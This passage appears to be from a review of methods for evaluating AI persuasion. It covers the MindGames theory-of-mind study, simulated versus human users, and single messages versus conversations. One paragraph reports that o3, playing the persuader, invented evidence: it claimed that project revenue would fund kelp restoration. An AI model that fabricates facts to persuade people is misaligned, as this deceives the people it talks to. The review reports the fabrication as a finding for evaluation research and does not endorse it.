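In the third, targets used their own values. Before the game, they said in a survey whether they would prefer each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same, and the researchers coded each answer as like, dislike or indifferent. A persuader could now win by changing what the target cared about, for instance by arguing that safety matters less than it seems. But the researchers no longer knew the target's values for certain and had to estimate them from a few survey answers.

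The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Human, hidden | o3, hidden | Human, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People playing assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 did significantly better than people in the revealed condition and significantly worse in the hidden condition, where its 6% was no better than the baseline. Against people, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments, but neither hidden difference was significant (51% versus 34%, p = 0.10; 43% versus 37%, p = 0.58). The results therefore show that o3 was no longer at a disadvantage in the hidden condition when the target was human, but not that it had an advantage.

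Even the most striking figure in the table, 94%, is statistically fragile. It represents 17 wins in 18 games, and the p-value for the comparison with 54% rose from 0.013 to 0.051 when Moore and colleagues corrected for testing seven hypotheses.

Oddly, people playing against the bot did slightly worse when they could see the target's mind than when they couldn't, although the difference was not significant. The researchers reran the revealed condition later because of an error, so the two groups did not play at the same time. In the revealed games, people can't have failed because they lacked information about the target. Moore and colleagues noted in 2025 that a player may have to track up to 17 pieces of information, and they suspected that many participants had trouble fully reading and understanding the instructions. Individual results ranged from winning no games to winning every game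 played.

So people and o3 seem to have failed against the bot for different reasons. People struggled to work out which facts to disclose, even when they had all the information they needed. o3 was good at this but did badly when it first had to get that information from the target. A single success rate from the hidden condition doesn't separate these two skills.

### Questions asked and facts disclosed

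The transcripts give some idea of how each persuader played. These are averages per game in the hidden condition.

| Target | Questions, human | Questions, o3 | Facts, human | Facts, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| People playing assigned values | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Against the bot, people asked more questions than o3 and disclosed few facts beyond the two they needed. o3 disclosed more than five of the nine, which makes the facts that help B hard to avoid. Moore and colleagues call o3's approach "scattershot" and people's interventions more "surgical", and they take this as a sign that people were modelling the target's mind and o3 was not.

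The question counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because people also asked the bot an average of 3.4 questions in the revealed condition, when the answers were already on their screens. Some of their questioning was probably conversational habit, in Ho and colleagues' sense, which this bot happened to reward. But people asked many more questions when they needed the answers, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

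Against human targets, all persuaders asked far fewer questions. Moore and colleagues think this is partly because people volunteer information. One target opened by saying they preferred proposal A, which gave o3 something to argue against without asking. o3 hardly changed its own approach, and kept disclosing four or five facts a game whether or not it could see the target's mental state. But the number of facts doesn't seem to explain its success, since games with more disclosures were not significantly more likely to end in a win.

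o3 also made things up. In one ocean energy game, it assured a target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game contains no such detail, only whether each proposal raises, lowers or leaves alone the three attributes. The bot would have ignored the kelp, but a person might well find it reassuring. A persuader's success with human targets may therefore depend partly on its willingness to invent evidence, which these success rates do not separate from any other skill.

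### Re-scoring the conversations by the bot's rule

To find out why human targets were easier to persuade, Moore and colleagues used the transcripts to calculate what the bot would have chosen given the same facts. With the bot's choices, o3's success rate in the hidden role-play games fell from 51% (22 of 43 games) to 2% (about one game), and the human persuaders' rate fell from 34% to 2%. In the revealed role-play games, o3's rate fell from 66% to 17% and the human persuaders' rate from 35% to zero. The pattern was similar when targets used their own values.

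Most of the winning conversations, then, did not contain what the bot would have needed to be persuaded. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuaders succeeded by some means that did not work on the bot. That is true, but some of those means have little to do with clever rhetoric.

One is the rule about ties. In the role-play games, people chose the proposal the bot would have chosen 61% of the time. In another 20% of games, they chose a different proposal that was just as good on the facts they had heard. Re-scoring lowered the overall success rate by about 40 percentage points, so ties seem to account for roughly half of the drop. In the invented game, a persuader who mentions only that A raises speed makes A and C equal. The bot then stays with C, but a person may well choose A, because the other player obviously wants it and the person loses nothing by switching.

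In the remaining 19% of games, the human target's choice was better than the bot's when judged on all the facts. In the invented game, for example, A is really worth 1 and C is worth 0, so a target who takes the persuader's word does better than one who waits for proof. A recommendation from someone who knows more than you is evidence, but the bot ignores it. The researchers also told targets on screen that they should listen to the other player to help make their choice. Persuading someone who has been given that instruction is weaker evidence of persuasive power than changing the mind of someone who had good reason to ignore the advice.

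Targets who followed the advice usually did not choose the best proposal, which was B in the invented game. In the role-play experiment, targets earned an average bonus of nine cents, although each optimal choice paid a dollar.

The re-scored figures are also weak evidence of what the persuaders could have done. A persuader who hears "OK, A it is" has no reason to disclose anything more, while the bot would have held out and might have drawn out the missing fact. Human persuaders beat the actual bot 29% of the time, but their conversations with people would have beaten it only 2% of the time. They were presumably just as capable when talking to people, but stopped earlier or took a different approach because an easier way was working.

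Finally, the calculation depends on GPT-4o detecting each disclosure. A human rater checked 74 messages and found disclosures in 34, of which GPT-4o had missed eight. Missing one decisive fact is enough to turn a win into a loss, so the re-scored rates are probably too low. But if GPT-4o misses about a quarter of disclosures, it should still detect both facts in more than half of the games in which a persuader stated them. Correcting for the misses might raise 2% to 4%, still far below 51%.

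### Can persuasion succeed without planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues argue that effective persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind, because o3 showed no evidence of it against the bot and still persuaded people. The first premise is the more doubtful, because several other things could explain a score of 6%.

Unlike the bot, people in normal conversation volunteer relevant information and tell you when you have misunderstood them. Language models learn from text full of such cooperation, and may depend on it more than people do. Moore and colleagues accept that the bot's silence may have put o3 at a disadvantage. However, the bot responds to irrelevant messages with a stock statement that it will answer questions about what it knows and likes, which is a fairly clear hint to ask.

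Another possibility is that o3 could have done the task but didn't realise what it required. The best evidence for this comes from the 2025 study, in which Moore and colleagues gave o1-preview several variants of the hidden game. In the standard version, o1-preview tended to start arguing immediately, disclosing 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. It also gained little from having eight messages, whereas people's success rate rose from zero after one message to about 20% after three and 29% by the end.

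A hint that o1-preview could ask about the target's preferences did not help much. But when it saw an example of a successful game before playing, its success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. When it had to choose its moves from a menu that listed asking and disclosing as options, it reached 80%, about the same as in the revealed condition. These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 games. The menu also removed the need for GPT-4o to interpret o1-preview's messages, which may account for part of the improvement.

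Moore and colleagues argued that knowing what to ask is part of theory of mind, since it implies having some idea of the other mind and of what you don't know about it. That seems right, but a model that needs one example before it starts asking has a different limitation from a model that can't use the answers. Two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had the second limitation. In some variants they asked many more questions but won no more often. Evaluators should use the standard score to measure what a model does by default, and the score from the most helpful variant to measure what it is able to do. The 2026 paper did not repeat the variants with o3, so only the standard score is available for that model.

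Limits on planning or memory are harder to rule out. The hidden condition requires a longer sequence of steps, and a model could fail to complete it for reasons unrelated to reasoning about minds. o3's 65% in the revealed condition shows only that it could handle the final calculation, not the whole sequence. Moore and colleagues say that the behaviour they observed doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

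GPT-4o classified the messages in both conditions, so its errors can't explain most of the gap between 6% and 65%. But it may have misread o3's messages more often than people's. In the games with human targets, for which the paper reports message lengths, o3 averaged about 250 characters a message and people averaged no more than about 100. The accuracy check did not examine o3's messages separately from people's.

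Evidence from other tests is limited. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) looked for a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles the human one. It did not find one in GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is older than o3 and isn't a reasoning model.

It is therefore fair to say that o3 did not display planning theory of mind in this game, but not that it has none. Either way, persuasion often succeeded without much planning of this kind, even when the persuaders were human. People are capable of such planning, and some demonstrated it against the bot. But when human persuaders talked to other people, they asked one or two questions, disclosed about two facts, and won a third of their games with conversations that would almost never have persuaded the bot.

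This may depend on the target. The people in these games had little at stake and had only just heard of the proposals they were discussing. Moore and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that targets who think carefully about each argument would be harder to persuade with generic material, and that human persuaders might do better than o3 with them.

### Games that did not count

The comparisons with human targets also use only a minority of the games: 184 of 413 in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. A few of the excluded games were incomplete, but the researchers excluded most because the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not match the best choice under the assigned or estimated values.

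In the third experiment, this rule removed 72% of o3's completed games in the hidden condition and 78% in the revealed condition, compared with 45% and 52% for human persuaders. The persuader had not yet written anything, so the persuader can't have caused the difference. The targets who played with o3 must have differed from those who played with people, perhaps by chance, since only 79 people took part in the whole experiment and many played several games.

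When Moore and colleagues put these games back in, o3's advantage over people in the hidden condition of the third experiment became significant, and the difference between o3's hidden and revealed scores was no longer significant. Those results also have a problem, because some of the restored targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start. With or without these games, o3's success rate against human targets in the hidden condition was well above the guessing rate, and the argument about persuasion depends mainly on that result.

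### Later models

o3 dates from April 2025, and MindGames results for later models do not seem to have been published. Extrapolating from the two OpenAI reasoning models tested so far would be unwise, since the newer one did worse. o1-preview scored 11 points below people in the hidden condition and 78% in the revealed condition, against o3's 23 points below and 65%.

The closest evidence on a later model comes from the experiment by Slater and colleagues, in which GPT-5 succeeded in planting beliefs by moving objects and characters around. Those characters had no preferences for it to discover, so the task is more like the revealed condition than the hidden one. The result suggests that GPT-5 can plan a change in someone's beliefs when it has all the relevant information, but it does not show whether GPT-5 would ask for information it lacked.

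Repeating the bot experiment on current models would be easy, because it needs no new participants and the code is public. It would also help to add a more talkative bot that volunteers what it likes and knows but chooses between proposals by the same rule. If a model failed with the silent bot but succeeded with the talkative one, the problem would be getting information out of an unhelpful partner. If it failed with both but succeeded in the revealed condition, the problem would more likely be keeping track of what it had learned during the conversation.

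## Choosing the conversation partner

In MindGames, replacing a programmed conversation partner with people changed which persuader did better. An evaluator therefore has to choose the partner as carefully as the model under test. The table lists the main options, from least to most realistic.

| Partner | Cost | Repeatability | What it can reveal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Writing the script, then almost nothing | Exact | Whether a model can do one well-defined thing | Ignores anything its author didn't foresee |
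| Simulated user | Usually well under a dollar a conversation | Good while the same model stays available | How systems compare over many tasks | Too cooperative, too articulate, too easily moved |
| Person playing a role | Roughly ten dollars a conversation | Same task, different people | How people phrase things, misunderstand and make mistakes | Misreads the instructions or doesn't care about the result |
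| Person acting as themselves | The same or more, plus the search for suitable people | Lowest | Whether someone's own beliefs or choices change | Differs from the people the claim is about |

A scripted program like MindGames's rational bot suits a narrow question, such as whether a model will ask for a fact it lacks. Most evaluators who want an open conversation without the expense of recruiting people now use a simulated user.

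### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a language model prompted to play the human side of a conversation. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tell the model that it is a human user trying to answer a particular exam question, and ask it for an opening message. At each later turn, they show it the conversation so far and ask it to write the next message or, if the conversation has answered the question, to give its answer.

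Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the general recipe as:

yₜ ~ π( · | I, S, Hₜ₋₁ )

The simulator π produces its next message yₜ from information about the user (I), the user's writing style (S) and the conversation so far (H). The model under test receives H but not I or S, because otherwise it would have nothing to find out.

In the road-charge test, *I* might include the resident's weekly drive to the hospital and her starting support of 30 out of 100. *S* might specify that she writes short messages without capital letters. Neither determines how far a good argument should move her, so the simulator has to supply that effect, although it is what a persuasion test is supposed to measure.

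Dou and colleagues found that simulators with only a basic prompt wrote long, polite messages that spelled out all their reasoning. They attribute this to training, since developers train these models to be assistants, not users. A good assistant answers fully, accepts corrections and stays pleasant, but few residents would do all of that.

### Simulated and human customers

The closest comparisons of simulated and human users come from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles retail and airline requests by talking to a customer and changing records in a database. The customer is normally a language model with written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. In 2026, two teams published studies in which people played the customer instead.

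Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

Differences in how people and simulators wrote may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with about 29% of people's. It was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. People complained more than simulators when things went badly ("This is ridiculous").

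To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by comparing the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

Score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100, and GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. These scores are averaged within four areas: style, information given, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The overall score is the average of the four area scores and two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the ratings of its service match those from people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

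A single index can hide large differences between the scores it combines. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for reactions to errors but only 45.1 for style. The behaviour scores also compare averages, so a simulator that is always mildly polite could match a population in which a few people are very polite and most are curt.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators, so evaluators can't assume that models released since this study have solved the problem. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, apparently because they had trouble following their role instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily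 mean that a simulator is realistic.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report a gain of nearly nine percentage points by changing the simulated customer, without improving the agent.

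The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent had completed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks that it had never completed. Because the tasks were spread evenly across these levels, the simulated success rate on the set is 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, and the two rates are close only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated rate was 0%, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated rate was 60%.

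Seshadri and colleagues therefore use a measure that does not let the errors cancel:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |

ECE stands for expected calibration error, sᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result for the US participants was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of that gap is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task three times in ten will fail five times in a row about one time in six, and the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five runs. New simulated runs on the 18 tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

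### SOTOPIA and characters with conflicting goals

Customers and service agents mostly want the same thing, but a persuader and a target often have different goals. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper led by the first author of the 451-person study, covers such cases with 90 scenarios for 40 characters with private goals. One character might want to sell an antique chair for $90 while the other wants to pay $80. The players take up to 20 turns and can speak, gesture, act or leave. GPT-4 then rates each player on seven dimensions, including whether they achieved their goal, kept their secrets and preserved the relationship.

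GPT-4's ratings are more reliable for some dimensions than others. When models were playing, its ratings of goal completion had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with only 0.22 for secret-keeping.

When both players are models, a model's score also depends on its partner. In one scenario, GPT-4 did not find a mutual friend because Llama-2 repeatedly failed to answer its questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out.

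For 20 of the hardest tasks, the researchers recruited people and did not tell them whether their partner was human. On the 0–10 scale for goal completion, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with human partners. People averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. GPT-4 wrote 45.5 words per turn and people wrote 16.8. People also bargained better. A GPT-4 buyer with a target price of $454 sometimes opened by offering $454, so the price could only go up, whereas a person began at $400. However, the researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4 found them hard, so the human lead is weak evidence about social situations in general.

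Simulated conversations are less realistic when one model knows both sides' secrets. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared dialogues written entirely by one model with dialogues between two models that each knew only their own character's goal. The characters reached a deal in 94% of bargaining scenarios when one model wrote both sides, and in 30% when two models did. In the mutual-friend scenarios, a character typically named the right friend 13% of the way through the single-model conversations, compared with 39% for the two-model ones. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on single-model dialogues, it became more agreeable, making deals 93% of the time, but hardly improved at finding mutual friends.

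For a persuasion test, this means keeping the persuader's instructions out of the simulated resident's prompt. If the prompt includes the chatbot's goal of raising the resident's support for the charge, the simulator may help the chatbot achieve it.

Later work in this line has continued to use models as partners and judges. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train models. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) tests models on 450 tasks against copies of themselves or against GPT-4o. A fixed partner makes the scores comparable, but a model can raise its score by learning what works on GPT-4o.

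### Simulated targets of persuasion

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tried to promote sustainable behaviour, especially using less single-use plastic. They ran the same experiment on three groups of about 1,200: American adults, simulated participants that each had the traits of one of those adults, and "synthetic" participants with invented profiles. Participants filled in a survey before and after either reading a fixed statement or chatting with a chatbot for five rounds.

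On a scale with a maximum of 1, intentions to behave more sustainably rose by 0.007 among people, 0.107 among simulated participants and 0.187 among synthetic ones. Giving the simulated participants real people's traits reduced the exaggeration, but their intentions still rose far more than people's did.

The survey also asked about participants' existing use of single-use plastic, which a short chat can't change. The human participants' average answer moved by 0.0005. The simulated participants' average moved by 0.21 and the synthetic participants' by 0.17, which Doudkin and colleagues interpret as a bias towards socially desirable answers. Adding a question like this is an easy way to check a simulator, because any large movement must be an artefact.

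The team had already used 15,000 simulated interactions to narrow seven persuasion strategies down to four. Such screening is sensible if simulation ranks the strategies correctly, even if it gets the size of their effects wrong, but there was no sign that the ranking was right. Across the four strategies, synthetic and human support for climate policies after the intervention correlated at −0.91, though with only four points this was not statistically significant. The chats had almost no effect on people beyond that of the fixed statement, apart from a few small exceptions among many comparisons.

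### Exam questions and medical advice

Simulated users also fail to reproduce the mistakes that people make when they ask a model for help. ChatBench contains 7,336 conversations in which people used GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B to answer 396 exam questions.

When the models answered on their own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the gap was between 5 and 9 points. Only 34% of conversations looked like the original benchmark, with the person copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. People often asked a related question instead, or left out information the model needed. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them.

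The next table shows how well three methods predicted which questions people would get right with a model's help. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Method of prediction | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone, in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| A simulated user with only a prompt | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| A simulated user trained on ChatBench conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

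Simulating the user with only a prompt gave worse predictions of people's performance than testing the model with no user. The simulator did not reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations about other questions improved the predictions considerably, although with Llama they were still only slightly better than those from testing the model alone.

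This also affects the theory-of-mind study by Gong and colleagues, whose ChatBench scores came from simulated conversations. They argued that established simulations already reliably assess tasks with a definite goal, but ChatBench's own results give less reason to be confident of that.

The most striking gap comes from medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

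By themselves, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures, so a hospital that relied on simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how much the chatbot would help people.

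### Checking a simulator against people

Dou and colleagues offer the best case for simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or writing documents. They then tested whether simulated users would lead to similar ratings of the models. With a basic prompt, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a detailed profile of each user, with traits such as message length, grammar and willingness to push back, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The human conversations cost about $10,000, and the simulations cost less than 3% of that.

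However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. The correlations therefore show how well a simulator can imitate someone whose behaviour the profile already describes, and they may be lower for new users. They also describe averages over groups of conversations, which are easier to predict than individual conversations.

People differ too much for any simulator to predict every conversation. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same model, they rated the model differently in 85% of pairs, and only one of them got the right answer in 35%. A fair standard for a simulator is how closely one group of people resembles another, and Zhou and colleagues made this comparison to get their figure of 92.7.

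To check a simulator for the road-charge test, the evaluator could have a few hundred residents talk to two or three persuader models and run the simulator with the same models. The evaluator would also need to simulate the comparison group, so as to compare effects and not just final ratings. Suppose the three models raise simulated support by 18, 15 and 6 points, and real support by 4, 3 and 1. The simulator would have ranked the models correctly and could help a developer choose between them. But a report that the best model moves residents by 18 points would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

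If the evaluator adjusts the simulator to match these residents, the final check needs different residents. Zhou and colleagues also recommend covering easy and hard tasks, and reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately. Repeating the analysis with a second simulator based on another company's model can also help, although two simulators can agree because they share the same bias.

### People playing a role and people acting as themselves

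The human customers in the τ-bench studies were playing roles too, so the human results also have problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with humans, but only 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human errors are ordinary confusion that a deployed agent would have to handle. Others may come from people misreading instructions about what they were supposed to want, which real customers don't need. The medical study has the same problem, because its participants did not have the symptoms they were asking about.

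Role-play is still the best choice when the evaluator needs to know the right answer. For example, an evaluator can't tell whether the wrong jacket was returned without knowing which one the customer meant to return. Role-play also allows tests that would otherwise be unethical or impractical, such as checking whether a chatbot tells someone who describes stroke symptoms to call an ambulance.

Small changes can make the participant's role less artificial. Chang and colleagues paid people ten cents for each correct answer so that they would care about being right. Dou and colleagues let people choose a maths problem or document that interested them, because randomly assigned ones led to shallow, generic conversations.

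Assigned roles have a more basic limitation in tests of persuasion. A participant told to oppose a road charge has no opinion of her own at stake and can drop the assigned one without losing anything. To show that a model changes people's minds, a study needs participants who hold the view in question. The drawback, as in MindGames, is that researchers are less certain what those participants want.

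### What people believe about their partner

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against whatever position they held. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

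Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. Because they had less reason to try to persuade an AI, they put less effort into defending their own views.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs…*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The chatbot reduced confidence in these beliefs whether participants thought it was an AI or a human expert, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two. The AI label might have been expected to help, since people may see an AI as more neutral or less judgemental than an expert, a possibility raised in PsyPost's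 *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

The two results are compatible. Tomaino compared an AI with another participant, while Boissin and colleagues compared one with an expert, whose authority might offset any extra arguing. Evidence may also matter more for a factual belief than for a preference about exercise. Nobody seems to have varied both the label and the kind of topic in the same experiment, so either explanation could be right.

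An evaluator should tell participants what they would believe about their conversation partner in the situation being tested. People who open a chatbot usually know that it is one, so a test of chatbot use should tell participants that they are talking to an AI. In a test of fake social media accounts, participants need to think that a person is writing, and the researchers have to tell them the truth afterwards. In either case, it helps to ask participants at the end who they thought they were talking to, because some will not have believed what they were told.

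### Whom to recruit and when to simulate

The right participants depend on the claim. A claim about residents and the road charge requires participants who live in the city, including enough who drive into the centre, because paid volunteers from elsewhere can agree to the charge without having to pay it. If the claim is that a model can win over opponents, the participants must be opponents before the chat starts, which the evaluator can check with a survey a few days earlier. A claim that a model is more persuasive than human campaigners requires a comparison with real campaigners, since outperforming volunteers who have never canvassed anyone shows much less.

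An average over a general panel can also hide large differences between groups. In the τ-bench study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age range. The simulated customer was also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Testing a claim that an agent works for the public requires enough people from each large group, and testing a claim about several countries requires enough people from each country.

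Simulated users are good for finding obvious faults before paying human participants. If a persuader can't hold a sensible conversation with a cooperative simulator, and the transcript shows that the simulator played its part properly, the persuader will probably do no better with a busy, annoyed resident. Success with a simulator is much weaker evidence of how the persuader will do with real people.

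An evaluator can use a simulated user in place of people after testing both on a sample of the same tasks and finding that they lead to the same conclusion. The people tested must be from the relevant population and have played no part in tuning the simulator. The comparison justifies using the simulator only for the kind of conclusion that was checked. If the simulator and the people produce the same ranking of persuaders, the evaluator can use the simulator to rank similar persuaders, but not to estimate how many people they would persuade.

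## Choosing between single messages and conversations

An evaluator designing a persuasion test has to decide whether participants will read a single finished message, as they would a leaflet or a post, or have a conversation with the model. In the largest experiment to compare the two formats, a conversation moved opinions about three points further on a 0-to-100 scale than a message from the same model. A month later, the two had almost the same effect. Smaller experiments found no clear difference even at first.

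Even the three-point lead doesn't show that being able to reply makes people easier to persuade. A conversation also gives people more to read, more facts and more time on the subject, all of which a longer leaflet could provide. A test with leaflets is enough to support a claim about leaflets, but the cause of the lead matters when an evaluator wants to use single messages, which are easier to test, to predict what a chatbot would do.

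### Direct comparisons

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated a political proposal, talked with a model that was trying to raise their support for it, and rated it again. They could stop after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about topics such as dogs or office work.

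In two of the three experiments, other participants read a 200-word persuasive message. The table shows how much each format changed opinions relative to the comparison group.

| Model and time of measurement | Message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediately | 6.1 points | 8.8 points |
| GPT-4o, one month later | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4.5, immediately | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |

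In a direct comparison, conversations outperformed single messages by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. The researchers describe these as advantages of 41% and 52%. The first percentage doesn't match their figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but the immediate gain is substantial either way.

After one month, conversations had kept 36% of their effect and messages about half of theirs. The researchers present the figure for conversations in the main text as evidence of lasting change, but the one-month figures for messages appear only in the supplement. The drop in conversations' lead over messages was statistically significant (p = 0.019), although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining lead of about a point. An evaluator interested in opinions a month later therefore has much less reason to prefer conversations than the headline result suggests.

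Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from conversation even at the start. They tested the theory that people change their minds more when they actively think an argument through, and having to reply should encourage this. In their experiments on controversial issues in the United States, the model always argued against the participant's original view, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). Some participants read one generic paragraph, some read a message tailored to traits such as their age and politics, and others exchanged six turns with the model. Neither the tailored messages nor the exchanges were clearly more persuasive than the generic paragraph.

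*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared the two formats with both human and AI partners. The 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew, on matters such as child allowances and a tax on fatty food. They then either read their partner's paragraph on each question or discussed the questions with their partner on Telegram, a messaging app. Afterwards, both groups answered the questions again. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

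| Partner | Read paragraphs | Talked on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| Person | 21.2% | 23.6% |

Telegram is a more natural setting than a survey page, and participants could write as much as they liked, in any order. But the experiment is weak evidence about persuasion. The researchers counted any changed answer, including a change away from the partner's view. They don't describe a group that answered twice without a conversation, so some participants might have changed their answers anyway. The AI's opinions were random, so it often agreed with the participant from the start, and the human partners' only instructions were to cover all five topics.

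Participants changed more answers after an initial disagreement, especially in conversation, which suggests that their partners had some influence. But each figure in the table comes from 50 people and 250 answers, and the difference between the two AI conditions is two answers. Even if all 250 answers were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about seven percentage points either way. If conversation really changed a third more answers than reading did, this experiment would probably have missed the difference.

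### Why the results may differ

Sample size is the simplest explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about this many people in each group:

n = 15.7 × (SD / d)² × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between people's ratings before and after. If SD is 24, as in the road-charge example, and r is 0.8, detecting a difference of three points takes about 360 people per group, and detecting one point takes about 3,300. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had about 1,500 people read the GPT-4o message and 926 read the GPT-4.5 one. They contrast their result with those of "smaller-scale studies", meaning Argyle and colleagues' work in particular.

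Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how their models used the conversations, randomly assigning them one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views and reflects them back, did worse than the basic instruction. This result counts against the idea that conversation works because the persuader listens, since deep canvassing depends more heavily on the other person's replies than any other strategy tested.

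If listening techniques work poorly for AI, that may also help explain why Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations over a good single message. Some of their conversations used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But other conversations in the same research used direct argument and had no clear advantage either.

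The number of facts is a more promising explanation for the three-point lead of conversations over 200-word messages, but it would not obviously account for all of it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the average conversation, with 5.6 claims, would gain 1.7 points over a message with no facts. This is only a rough check, because 5.6 is an average over many models and the strategies differed in more than their number of claims.

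The effect of time is harder to assess. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, while the conversations lasted nine minutes. Some of the conversations' lead could come from eight more minutes of thinking about the proposal. The comparison group doesn't help test this because it spent its time on other subjects.

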